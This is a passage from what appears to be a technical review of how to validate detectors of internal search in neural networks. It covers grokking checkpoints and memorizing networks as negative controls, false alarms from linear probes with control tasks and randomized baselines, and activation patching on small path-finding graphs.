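An unchanged answer can also mislead, because a network that searches only two steps ahead does not react to a swap at the third step. The researcher should therefore also swap the edges one step closer, replacing B to D and C to E with B to E and C to D. This again changes the correct first step towards G from C to B, while a dead-end rule again gives the same answer, since B and C still have one outgoing edge each.

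The output probabilities are a more sensitive test than the answers. Suppose the average probability of B for goal G rises from 48% to 52% when the swap makes B correct. The network's preferred answer may rarely change, but the distant edges affect its output. The network is therefore using more than a local rule and should not serve as a control.

### Grokking

An early checkpoint is convenient to use as a control, but it calls for caution because of grokking. Researchers often save checkpoints throughout training, and an early one has the same architecture, data and starting weights as the network that later searches. It also scores badly on new graphs. In grokking, however, a network fits its training examples early, scores near chance on unseen ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly.

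In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens between memorizing and generalizing in a one-layer transformer. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, at five different frequencies, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations.

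Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure two things. One was how well the network did with only those frequencies in its output. The other was how well it did on its training examples without them. The results divide training into three phases:

- Memorization, up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The network fits its examples and does not use the five frequencies.
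- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The training answers depend more and more on the five frequencies. Performance on unseen sums does not improve.
- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay, a pressure in training that shrinks the weights, removes the memorizing components, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improves.

A checkpoint from epoch 9,000 would therefore fail on new sums even though it already contains the general circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. It explains that test performance jumps during cleanup because good performance requires both a general solution and the absence of memorization. If search develops this way on graphs, a detector that reports search in a late plateau checkpoint is correct, and the researcher would mistake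 its report for a false alarm.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trained small attention-free networks to give the result of performing two rearrangements of five objects in succession. There are 120 possible rearrangements. Every run had memorized its training pairs by step 390, but the median run reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs only at step 64,050. At step 10,000, 96% of the structured part of the output distinguished only between rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and those that take an odd number. That distinction alone leaves 60 possible answers, so it can't give an accuracy above 1 in 60. The component that eventually solved the task began to grow in the middle of the delay between memorizing and generalizing, and overtook the even-odd component only near the end.

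In that case, a checkpoint from early in the plateau contains a general rule that cannot solve the problem. On graphs, the equivalent would be a rule that narrows the answer to the start node's neighbours, which is acceptable in a heuristic-only control. But Jeong and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation was moving towards the right solution long before its test accuracy rose, so the plateau has no obvious point at which checkpoints become unsafe to use as controls.

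Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked for such a point by measuring how tightly the network groups unseen inputs that share an answer, compared with how far apart it places the groups. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, this ratio passed a preset threshold 500 to 1,300 steps before the jump, which came between steps 4,200 and 5,900. In one run on the rearrangement task, it passed the threshold at step 5,400, and the jump came 14,800 steps later. That single run is weaker evidence because two other measures, including one that normally lags behind the jump, also signaled it more than 12,000 steps early. The eight shorter runs still show that something general can be forming while test accuracy is poor.

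*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive measures like those of Nanda and colleagues from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Using such measures to certify checkpoints for graph search would therefore require reverse-engineering the searching network first, with the kind of method that the controls are supposed to test. The epoch numbers do not carry over either. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a delayed jump with no memorizing solution and suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several different mechanisms.

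### Memorizers that stay memorizers

Some networks never reach the jump. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory that helps predict which ones. It describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights, and weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. Each new training example makes the memorizing circuit less efficient, because it has one more example to store. The generalizing circuit already handles the new example, so its efficiency stays the same.

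The generalizing and memorizing circuits should then be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Well above that size, the generalizing circuit eventually dominates, although it forms more slowly. Well below it, memorization remains the better solution and grokking should not happen. Varma and colleagues tested two surprising consequences. Near the critical size, a network's accuracy jumped late and only partway, to 83% in their example. When they continued training an already grokked network on a dataset below the critical size, its test accuracy collapsed.

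This gives a way to make a stable memorizer on graphs. The researcher trains networks on, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 prompts, continues long after the networks have fitted their prompts, and finds the training-set size at which some begin to solve new graphs. Networks trained on far fewer prompts than that then serve as the controls. Varma and colleagues point out that if there are few possible inputs, even training on all of them may not favour the general solution, so there may be no such size for the seven-node graph with sorted edges. That would make controls easier to produce, but only a long training run can confirm it.

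The mix of examples matters as well as their number. For questions that combine two stored facts, *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) puts the threshold for slow generalization at about 3.6 combined facts per single fact, though this figure is rough and depends on the architecture.

### Half-built reasoning in two-hop networks

Answering two-step questions from memorized facts is the most similar well-studied task to path-finding on a graph stored in a network's weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities. To answer a typical question, such as "When was Barack's wife born?", the network must get from Barack to Michelle and from Michelle to 1964 without writing down the middle step. The networks fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps,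 but their accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar facts was then at most 9.2%. They needed about 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of these combinations right.

Before the jump, the researchers could already read the middle entity from the activations, but it had very little effect on the answer. They concluded that the network was probably still mostly memorizing, linking each whole question directly to its answer. The middle entity's presence is not very surprising, because the network also trained on the single facts, so at the word "wife" it had learned to produce "Michelle" as the answer to a shorter question. The later layers had not yet learned to use the middle entity.

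Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, measured this in a similar setup. In the memorization phase, they could read the middle entity 92.1% of the time for facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions. But when they moved the corresponding activation into a different question, the model almost never gave the answer that the transplanted entity implied.

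Such a checkpoint can't show whether a detector works, because it is unclear whether it counts as a negative control. It has computed the first step of a route but, as far as the evidence shows, does not use it. If a detector reports multi-step reasoning there, one could call that a false alarm, since the answer comes from memory, or a correct detection of half the mechanism.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reported that grokked and non-grokked transformers follow the same reasoning path. In that paper, "non-grokked" refers to networks that trained on fuller data, in which the rarer facts also appeared in two-hop questions, and that learned to answer correctly within 300,000 steps with no long delay. The grokked network trained on sparser data and took about a million steps to reach the same result. Because the non-grokked networks were not early checkpoints,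 the finding does not show that a network reasons the same way before and after the jump, which would rule out every early checkpoint as a control.

So whether accuracy jumps late is not enough to establish that a network is a negative or a positive control. A network without a delayed jump may simply have learned the general method promptly, and He and colleagues also produced networks whose accuracy jumped late but whose correct answers did not come through the middle entity. In their ordinary grokking run, the network began to recover the right middle entity for the rarer facts within about 200,000 steps of fitting its training data, long before it could reliably use that entity. Their experiments cover only transformers that reuse one set of weights in every layer, and they compared paths by reading entities from activations, which may miss some differences between the paths.

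### Which checkpoints are safe

The safest trained controls are networks that have no general method to discover. A network trained on random answers that stay fixed throughout training can serve as a control at any point in training. A network that memorized true answers can serve as one if its training set was far below the critical size, training it much longer did not improve its performance on new graphs, and swapping edges in new prompts does not change its average output probabilities.

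An early checkpoint that has learned only to pick a neighbour of the start can serve as a heuristic-only network under the same edge-swap condition. Cohen and colleagues observed a similar early stage, in which their networks could find a path only if a single edge joined the start to the goal. Accuracy then rose on all longer paths at the same time. A checkpoint from well before that rise, rather than just before it, is a reasonable candidate.

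Plateau checkpoints from a run that later generalizes are unsafe controls, and the risk grows as the jump approaches. Networks with middling accuracy on new graphs are also unsafe, because they may both memorize and search. An undertrained network that has seen a constant supply of fresh graphs is unsafe too. It has had nothing to memorize, so any accuracy above guessing must come from some general method.

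A network that once generalized and then lost the ability is also unsafe as a control. The loss can come from further training on a small dataset, as in Varma and colleagues' experiment, or from very long training alone. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) documents large drops in test accuracy long after the jump in test accuracy. Parts of the general circuit may survive in such a network, and its poor score would not reveal them.

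### Maps instead of tables

Some networks answer correctly on unseen problems but do not seem to search. The clearest case is the networks that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on one fixed path-star graph, which formed an internal map of it. They trained some of these networks only on the first step, for 75% of the arms, so the networks got no help from the later steps. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on the remaining arms was as high as 100%.

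The paper contrasts two ways of storing a graph. Each node *u* has a list of numbers, Φ(*u*). In a lookup memory, these lists are arbitrary, and a separate table *W* records which nodes are joined:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

In what the paper calls a geometric memory, the table disappears and the lists themselves carry the information:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose training has moved B, D and F close to (1, 0), and C, E and G close to (0, 1). For goal G, neighbour B then scores about 0 and neighbour C about 1, so the network steps to C. Neither B nor C shares an edge with G, so in the lookup version both would score low and the network would have to look up one edge after another.

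The simplest control, a network that learns one fixed graph, can form a map. Maps formed even on tiny graphs and in networks trained only on single edges. On these graphs a lookup memory formed in two steps of gradient descent and a map in about a hundred, so even a short training run does not protect against a map. It is safer to freeze the node lists at their random starting values and train only one layer between them. Small networks with this restriction still fitted the edges but could store them only in a table, which makes them lookup networks by construction. Networks with frozen lists also failed to find unseen paths.

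The argument for counting the unfrozen network as a negative control is that, when it answers, it has no graph in its prompt and extends no path. It makes one comparison for each neighbour, using distances it learned during training. The frozen version's failure also supports the view that the map makes the unseen routes possible. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) adds a theoretical account in which a transformer can use structured representations of this kind to answer multi-hop questions, such as who the mother of someone's wife is.

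The argument against using this network as a control is that its map contains much of what a search would produce. F lies close to D and B on the map because they are on the same arm, so a detector may correctly find information about the whole route. In the study, transformers also formed a less regular map than simpler models did, so a transformer may combine the map with ordinary lookup in ways that nobody has traced.

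The network is a fair and demanding negative control for a detector of search in the sense used here. If a detector is meant only to find information about later steps, finding some in this network is not an error, so the network would be the wrong control.

### Comparing distances on a graph in the prompt

The networks in *Spectral Journey* are a harder case because their graphs change with every prompt. Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to output shortest paths in undirected graphs, shuffling the edges and renaming the nodes each time. These networks reached 99.42% on unseen graphs, while one-layer networks failed.

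The network showed no sign of using the usual step-by-step algorithms. The first layer seemed to assign similar positions to edges that were close together in the graph. In the second layer, some attention heads picked out the edges at the current node, and others picked out the edges at the goal. The network then appeared to choose the edge at the current node that was closest to an edge at the goal.

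These positions resemble a standard construction called a spectral embedding. To build one, draw a new graph in which every original edge becomes a point, and join two points if their edges share a node. For the running example, with the arrows ignored, this gives a single line:

DF – BD – AB – AC – CE – EG

Then form the Laplacian, a matrix with each point's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two points are joined. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values that the matrix only rescales, and those with the smallest non-zero rescaling factors change most gradually along the links. Here the most gradual pattern gives the six points the values 0.97, 0.71, 0.26, −0.26, −0.71 and −0.97. The goal G lies on edge EG, at −0.97. From A, edge AC is 0.71 away and edge AB is 1.23 away, so the right step is to C. (Cohen and colleagues used a rescaled matrix and often several patterns at once.)

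This procedure passes every test described above. It works with any labels and on new graphs. It also passes the edge-swap test because, once D leads to G, the edge at the goal is at the other end of the line and the closest edge at A is AB.

This method never extends a path and only compares the available next steps by estimated distance, so one can argue that it is not search. But the estimates come from the graph in the prompt and depend on its distant edges. Standard ways of calculating eigenvectors repeatedly pass values along the edges, which is close to extending every candidate in parallel. The evidence about the mechanism is also indirect. For networks with one, two or four heads, the similarity between the network's distances and the spectral ones was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper's own program based on the idea scored 99.32%, close to the network's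 score, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two use the same method.

This network fits neither group, so it is best to run the detector on it and report the result separately. A detector would be marked wrong for responding to real computation on distant edges if the network were a negative control, and for failing to find an extension of paths that may never happen if it were a positive one. The boundary matters beyond small graphs since, as Ma and Sojoudi note, large trained models appear to search only approximately, guided by heuristics.

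### The cost of mislabelled controls

Even careful checks will let some searching networks through. If *c* is the share of supposed negative controls that in fact search, the rate of alarms among them will be:

observed rate = (1 − *c*) × false-positive rate + *c* × sensitivity

Take 100 controls, of which ten search, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%. It raises 4.5 false alarms on average among the 90 genuine controls and correctly reports search in nine of the other ten. The observed rate is 13.5%, which makes the detector look almost three times as unreliable as it is. Even if it never raised a false alarm, its observed rate would be 9%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

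A researcher who knew *c* and the sensitivity could rearrange the formula to recover the true rate. In practice *c* is unknown, because a researcher who could identify the mislabelled controls would already have removed them. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because a detector that finds 90% of fully trained searching networks may find a much smaller share of the half-formed ones that are most likely to be mislabelled as controls.

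The error matters most for good detectors, because it equals *c* multiplied by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the error stays below half a percentage point only if no more than about one control in 180 searches. Behavioural tests on saved checkpoints are unlikely to exclude searching networks that reliably. A smaller set of networks with blocked attention, frozen node lists or coin-toss answers will usually give a more trustworthy estimate than a large collection of checkpoints that perform badly on new graphs.

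## False alarms from probes

To look for search with a probe, a researcher picks a quantity that a search would have to compute, such as a later node on the path, the distance to the goal, or the set of nodes reachable from a given node. The researcher records activations from searching networks and from controls, at the same layer and token, and trains a separate probe for each network to predict the quantity from them. All the probes are of the same kind and are trained with the same settings and number of examples. The researcher then tests each probe on graphs that were not used to train it. The method passes if the probes do well on the searching networks and no better than chance on the controls.

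A probe on a memorizing network must be tested on graphs that the network has memorized but the probe was not trained on. With 500 memorized prompts, a researcher could train the probe on 400 and test it on the other 100, keeping both goals of each graph on the same side of the split. The searching network should get the same 500 prompts.

The baseline for guessing is also easy to set too low. Suppose the probe must name the node two steps ahead of A, on two-arm graphs with seven labels. A blind guess is right 14% of the time. If the probe can read the start and the goal from the activations, five labels remain and its score can rise to 20%. If it can also read the start's two neighbours, which a heuristic-only network must represent, its score can reach 33%. These figures are calculated from the example. None of this requires search, so a score of 33% would not be evidence of it, even though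 it is more than twice the blind score. A control network gives a realistic baseline without a list of every such clue.

### When the goal gives the answer away

On a fixed graph, the probe's task can be trivial. Every path from A to F goes through D, and every path from A to G goes through E. To identify the node two steps ahead, the probe only has to distinguish F from G. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, can separate any two different lists of numbers. So it can score 100% on a lookup network, even at the goal token before the first layer, where the network hasn't computed anything yet.

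The other quantities fail in the same way. The distance from A to the goal is one if the goal is B or C, two if it is D or E, and three if it is F or G. The set of reachable nodes depends only on the start.

A probe can raise a false alarm even when the prompt includes an edge list. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, networks memorized a 10-node graph before adapting to parts of it. During the memorization stage, they reached 100% accuracy when given only a start and a goal, so a probe could learn the later nodes from the goal. On larger graphs, more of their paths were valid in the full graph than in the part they had been shown, which suggests that they were still relying on memorized edges.

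On a large fixed graph, a researcher might test the probe on goals it has not seen. A probe that merely attaches an answer to each goal would fail this test, but one that reads an internal map could pass. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained transformers on fixed graphs that branch at every node, and the networks found some paths to goals held out of training. If such a network has placed D near F in its map, a probe may find the right region even for an unfamiliar goal.

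Training the same probe directly on the input is a quick check for false alarms. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared probes on the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with probes on the raw board. On the fixed graph, a probe on the raw prompt would also score 100%, which would show that the network's computation had added nothing to the result.

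### When the first step gives away the rest

Fresh labels in every prompt stop the goal from revealing the answer, but the two-arm graph has another weakness. After B, the path can only continue to D and F. A network that has memorized its prompts has the correct first step in its activations by the last layer, and it can get D by looking up one more edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that networks trained to output whole paths readily learn this one-edge lookup. The probe may then find D even though the network has done no search.

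Branching after the first step removes this shortcut:

A → B → D → J → F
A → B → H → K → L
A → C → E → M → G
A → C → I → N → O

The first step B is now compatible with both D and H. If the four goals are equally common, a probe that uses only the first step and the graph can correctly predict the second node at most 50% of the time.

The extra node before each goal is meant to keep a probe from finding D in a network that only looks up the node before the goal. In the original graph, D comes just before F. A network can apply a rule such as "step to the goal if it is adjacent" by finding the edge that ends at the goal and checking whether it begins at A. For goal F, that edge begins at D, so even a heuristic-only network may hold D in its activations. In the longer graph, the same lookup gives J, and D is two edges from both the start and the goal. The labels must still change from prompt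 to prompt, because otherwise D could again be inferred from the goal alone.

Probes for distance and reachability also have confounds. Longer routes usually come with longer edge lists, so a distance probe may be measuring the length of the prompt. A probe may also pick up a different quantity that varies with the intended one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports probes for the value of a position, meaning the reward the network expects from it, but notes that they were probably measuring the number of squares on the planned route, which almost fully determines the value.

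Reachability is uninformative in the running example because A leads to every other node, so a probe that always output "reachable" would never be wrong. The graph needs plenty of unreachable nodes, and they should have about as many edges per node as the reachable ones.

### Backward chaining in a six-layer network

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known probing results on a task like the running example. The task used random binary trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children, with a leaf (a node with no children) as the goal. The prompt listed the edges in shuffled order, followed by the goal and the root, and the network had to output the path from root to goal.

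The network had six layers with one attention head each, a width of 128 and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the entire correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The paper's formula gives about 200 quintillion possible labelled trees, so memorization cannot explain this score.

Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the network works backwards from the goal. In the first layer, attention copies the source of each edge onto the token for its target, so one token holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the final token. In each later layer, the attention head can find the edge that ends at the current node and copy that edge's source to the final token. For goal F in the running example, the second layer would fetch D and the third B. Six layers can climb five edges this way.

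For goals farther away, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins the pieces that overlap. As a fallback for cases this doesn't solve, the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children, which is the dead-end rule from the running example. A network can contain a local rule and still search, so finding the rule doesn't qualify it as a negative control.

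The probes were trained on 8,000 examples and tested on another 8,000. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column is an assessment of what each quantity implies, not a result from the paper.

| Quantity | Score at an earlier stage | Score at a later stage | Would a network without search need it? |
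|---|---|---|---|
| Whole edge, at its target token | 0.11 before layer 1 | 1.00 after layer 1 | Yes, if it uses the edges at all |
| Goal, at the path token | 0.03 before layer 1 | 1.00 after layer 1 | Yes |
| Children of the current node | 0.48 after layer 5 | 0.98 after layer 6 | Yes, for the dead-end rule |
| Which children are leaves | 0.50 after layer 5 | 0.96 after layer 6 | Yes, for the dead-end rule |
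| Partial paths, at spare tokens | Not reported | 0.93 after layer 4 | No |

Only the partial paths are specific to search. The researchers used the network's attention patterns to work out which partial path to expect at each token, so the probe for partial paths mainly confirms that the information the heads appeared to copy had arrived.

The stronger evidence comes from causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the proposed explanation is right. Brinkmann and colleagues proposed that the head in layer *ℓ* writes the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore swapped in that head's output from a different tree with the same node in that place, and measured the share of performance that survived:

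recovered share = (scrubbed loss − uniform loss) / (normal loss − uniform loss)

The uniform loss is the loss of a network that gives every token the same score. The recovered share was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the explanation still fitted most of the behaviour of the first four layers, but not of the last two. Replacing the activations at the spare tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a clear effect on longer paths, as expected from the account of partial paths.

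The baselines for the edge probes were the activations before the first layer and those at the source token, where the score reached only 0.19. Neither the paper nor its seven appendices include a probe on an untrained or memorizing network, or a probe trained on random labels. The probe scores are therefore little help in estimating how often the same probes would raise false alarms. The case for search is still good, because it rests on the scrubbing results and the accuracy on unseen trees. The analysis covered only prompts that list edges from the leaves up to the root. An edge's position in such a list partly reveals its depth, so a control would need the same ordering.

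### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this that needs no second network. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language network, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

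The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are poor evidence that it found more grammar in the network. With 10 hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Training the probe on fewer examples also raised selectivity in this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not raise it consistently.

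Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on it and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so training would have seemed to add almost nothing if they had measured only accuracy. But selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer.

On the fixed seven-node graph, the corresponding control would assign a random "later node" to each goal, such as E to F and D to G. The probe would learn this false rule as easily as the true one, so its selectivity would be zero. The control task exposes this confound if the researcher ties the random labels to the goal.

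*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly fits a control to a suspected confound. Its probes predicted whether an activation taken from a chain of written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting their position. One control shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. A graph version could shuffle the second node among prompts that share a first step. On the fixed two-arm graph, this would change nothing because B always leads to D. The resulting zero selectivity would be a sign that the probe may be detecting only the first step.

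*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions a premise of selectivity, that accuracy on random labels depends on the probe alone. The paper tested a method that probes a network through prompts, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results give some support to the paper's doubt about the premise, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer but about 65% with its second.

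A control task also cannot show how information got into the activations. A network that has memorized the whole path for each of 500 prompts may have the second node in its activations because it stored that node, or because it stored the first step and looked up one edge. A probe could then read the second node on prompts it was not trained on but perform at chance with shuffled labels, so its selectivity could be as high as for a network that searches. Running the probe on the memorizing network shows that the same result can occur without search.

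### Comparing with randomized networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments that show how much a conclusion can depend on the baseline. In each, the researchers trained linear probes on a language network and on 100 randomized versions of it, then ranked the real network's score against those of the randomized versions.

The first experiment used BERT, a language network from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes distinguished positive from negative sentences much better than guessing at every layer. However, their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of the randomized networks at any layer, though the later layers showed an upward trend.

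Probes for parts of speech, again in BERT, did best in the middle layers. The results looked strong compared with a baseline that always gives the most common tag, but the effects were much smaller when compared with the randomized networks, and only the middle layers stood out. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the input words and survives a pass through random layers.

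The last experiment probed a small language model, Pythia-160M, for the latitude and longitude of named places. As a baseline, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the input representations. These representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the finding held, but the layers contributed far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

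Random layers would pass on the goal in the same way, so a probe on an untrained network could reach 100% on the fixed seven-node graph. This control takes little compute and is enough to expose that confound. The problem with the first step requires a trained control, because an untrained network can't find that step.

### Trained networks with search-like activations

Some trained comparisons come from latent reasoning models, which feed their final activations back in as the next input instead of writing out intermediate steps. Researchers call each such input a latent thought. Earlier work on Coconut, a method for building such models, found that the thoughts seemed to spread over several candidate nodes and then settle on those leading to the target. Researchers took this as a sign of breadth-first search, which explores all nodes one step away, then all nodes two steps away, and so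 on. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) objects that this evidence did not show the model needed the apparent search to solve the task.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested a matched network that received learned filler tokens instead of its own activations. The network showed the same pattern without the feedback that was supposed to produce it. Removing the thoughts from Coconut lowered its accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that a fine-tuned Coconut model scored 99.0% with or without its thoughts, but a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them.

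These results count against the idea that the thoughts carry out the search. They don't give a false-positive rate for search detection, because the models that didn't need their thoughts may still have searched while reading the prompt.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, came closer to comparing networks that search with networks that use local rules. They trained five versions of one four-layer network to decide which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a start node. All did fairly well on routes of three to six steps, but three versions relied heavily on local cues such as the number of edges entering a node. The two latent reasoning versions relied on them much less and did best on routes of seven to twelve steps.

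Cheng and Zhang checked whether problems whose sets of nodes differed more at a given search depth also produced activations that differed more, rather than training probes. Two of the three cue-based networks showed almost no match with the order in which a search would reach the nodes. The third, which writes out its reasoning, showed some match even though it did worst on the longer routes. This may be because it was trained on written paths, so its activations have to represent the nodes it is writing. The match looks like a partial false alarm, but three kinds of network are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and relying on local cues does not prove that a network never searches.

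### Choices that lower the risk

Researchers can reduce false alarms before training a probe by changing the labels in every prompt, adding branches, and choosing a target far from both the start and the goal. Linear probes are the safest default because Hewitt and Liang found them to be the most selective kind. They should be trained on no more examples than necessary.

The researcher should also choose the layer and token in advance, or choose them on separate data. As an illustration, a prompt for the seven-node graph has 14 tokens if each edge takes two and the start and goal take one each, so a six-layer network allows 84 probes. If each probe has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about four will pass. A researcher who reports the best of the 84 probes for the searching network must do the same for every control.

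A probe that finds D in a lookup network may be correct, because the information may really be there. Networks do hold information about the future that they don't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied language models completing rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, linear probes could predict the word that would end the second line. They then replaced the activations at that point with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because those models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

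The lookup network's score is a false alarm only if the researcher claims that the network searched for D, not just that D can be read from its activations.

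## False alarms from activation patching and causal tests

Activation patching, unlike a probe, can show that a network uses the information in its activations. But a lookup network also needs the goal from its prompt to find the right row of its table, so a patch that changes the goal changes its answer, just as it would in a network that searches.

### One patch, step by step

A patching experiment starts with two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each token in one has a counterpart in the other. In the running example, the clean prompt lists the six edges and asks for the path from A to G. The altered prompt lists the same edges in the same order but asks for the path from A to F. The correct first step is C on the clean prompt and B on the altered one.

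The researcher chooses a site, such as the goal token after the second layer, and overwrites its activation in the clean run with the value from the altered run. The outcome measure is normally a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a network gives to a possible next token, so here the difference is:

*z* = score of B − score of C

Suppose *z* is −4 on the clean prompt, +4 on the altered prompt and +2 in the patched run. The patch has moved the answer six of the possible eight points:

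effect = (patched *z* − clean *z*) / (altered *z* − clean *z*) = 6/8 = 75%

With these invented numbers, the network's preferred answer changes once the effect passes 50%. A simple detector might therefore report search if the average effect at one site exceeds 50% over several hundred pairs. As with probes, the researcher should fix the site and the threshold in advance.

Patching some sites gives a 100% effect in every network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for replacing the activations of all tokens in one layer, and for replacing the last layer's output at the final token. In both cases, nothing from the clean prompt can reach the answer, so the patched run reproduces the altered prompt's scores exactly, regardless of how the network computed them.

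### Patching the goal

The two prompts above differ only in the goal token. Patching that token before the first layer turns the clean prompt into the altered one, so any network that answers both prompts correctly shows an effect of 100%.

The lookup network from *ALPINE* shows why this effect is not evidence of search. It scores each candidate *k* as *M*(A, *k*) + *V*(goal, *k*), where *M* and *V* are its stored tables. Patching F into the goal's place swaps one row of *V* for another, which lowers C's score and raises B's. The network never evaluates D or E. A detector that treats this effect as a sign of search would have a false-positive rate of 100% on lookup networks that get both answers right.

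A network that only avoids dead ends ignores the goal, so *z* is the same on both prompts and the formula divides by zero, or in practice by a little noise. A tiny change in *z* can then look like an enormous effect, so researchers should report the raw change as well as the percentage.

### Patching a distant edge

A more informative pair of prompts comes from the edge-swap test. In the altered prompt, D leads to G and E to F, so the correct first step towards G changes from C to B. The researcher patches only the tokens of the two changed edges. (In chess there is no such simple swap, and Jenner and colleagues used a weaker network to select their altered positions.)

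The patch has to change both edges at once. If only D to F becomes D to G, both arms lead to G and either first step is right, so even a perfect search need not change its first step. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a similar example with two film reviews that differ in two words. At an early layer, patching either word alone moved the model's verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer.

The table gives the results to expect from patches made before the first layer. (These are predictions, not measurements.)

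| Network | Goal patched | Two distant edges patched |
|---|---|---|
| Searches three steps ahead | Answer flips | Answer flips |
| Lookup on one fixed graph, decoy edges in the prompt | Answer flips | No effect |
| Has memorized both prompts | Answer flips | Answer flips |
| Has memorized coin-toss answers to both prompts | Flips in half of pairs, as often away from the right answer as towards it | The same |
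| Avoids dead ends | No effect | No effect |
| Attention to distant edges blocked | No consistent effect | Exactly no effect |
| Random weights | Small changes unrelated to the right answer | The same |

The distant-edge patch avoids false alarms on most of the controls but, like the edge-swap test, doesn't distinguish a network that has memorized both prompts from one that searches. The memorizing network's answer depends on a distant edge even though the network hasn't followed one.

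Whether the coin-toss control exposes this problem depends on which pairs the researcher keeps. Across all pairs, flips towards and away from the right answer cancel out. If the researcher keeps only the pairs in which the network answers both prompts correctly, about a quarter of the total, every patch flips the answer in the right direction and the control looks exactly like a searching network.

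For the memorizing controls, both prompts in a pair must come from the memorized set. If 500 prompts are drawn at random from 5,040, only about one in ten will have its edge-swapped partner in the set, so the researcher should add the partners deliberately.

### Interchange interventions

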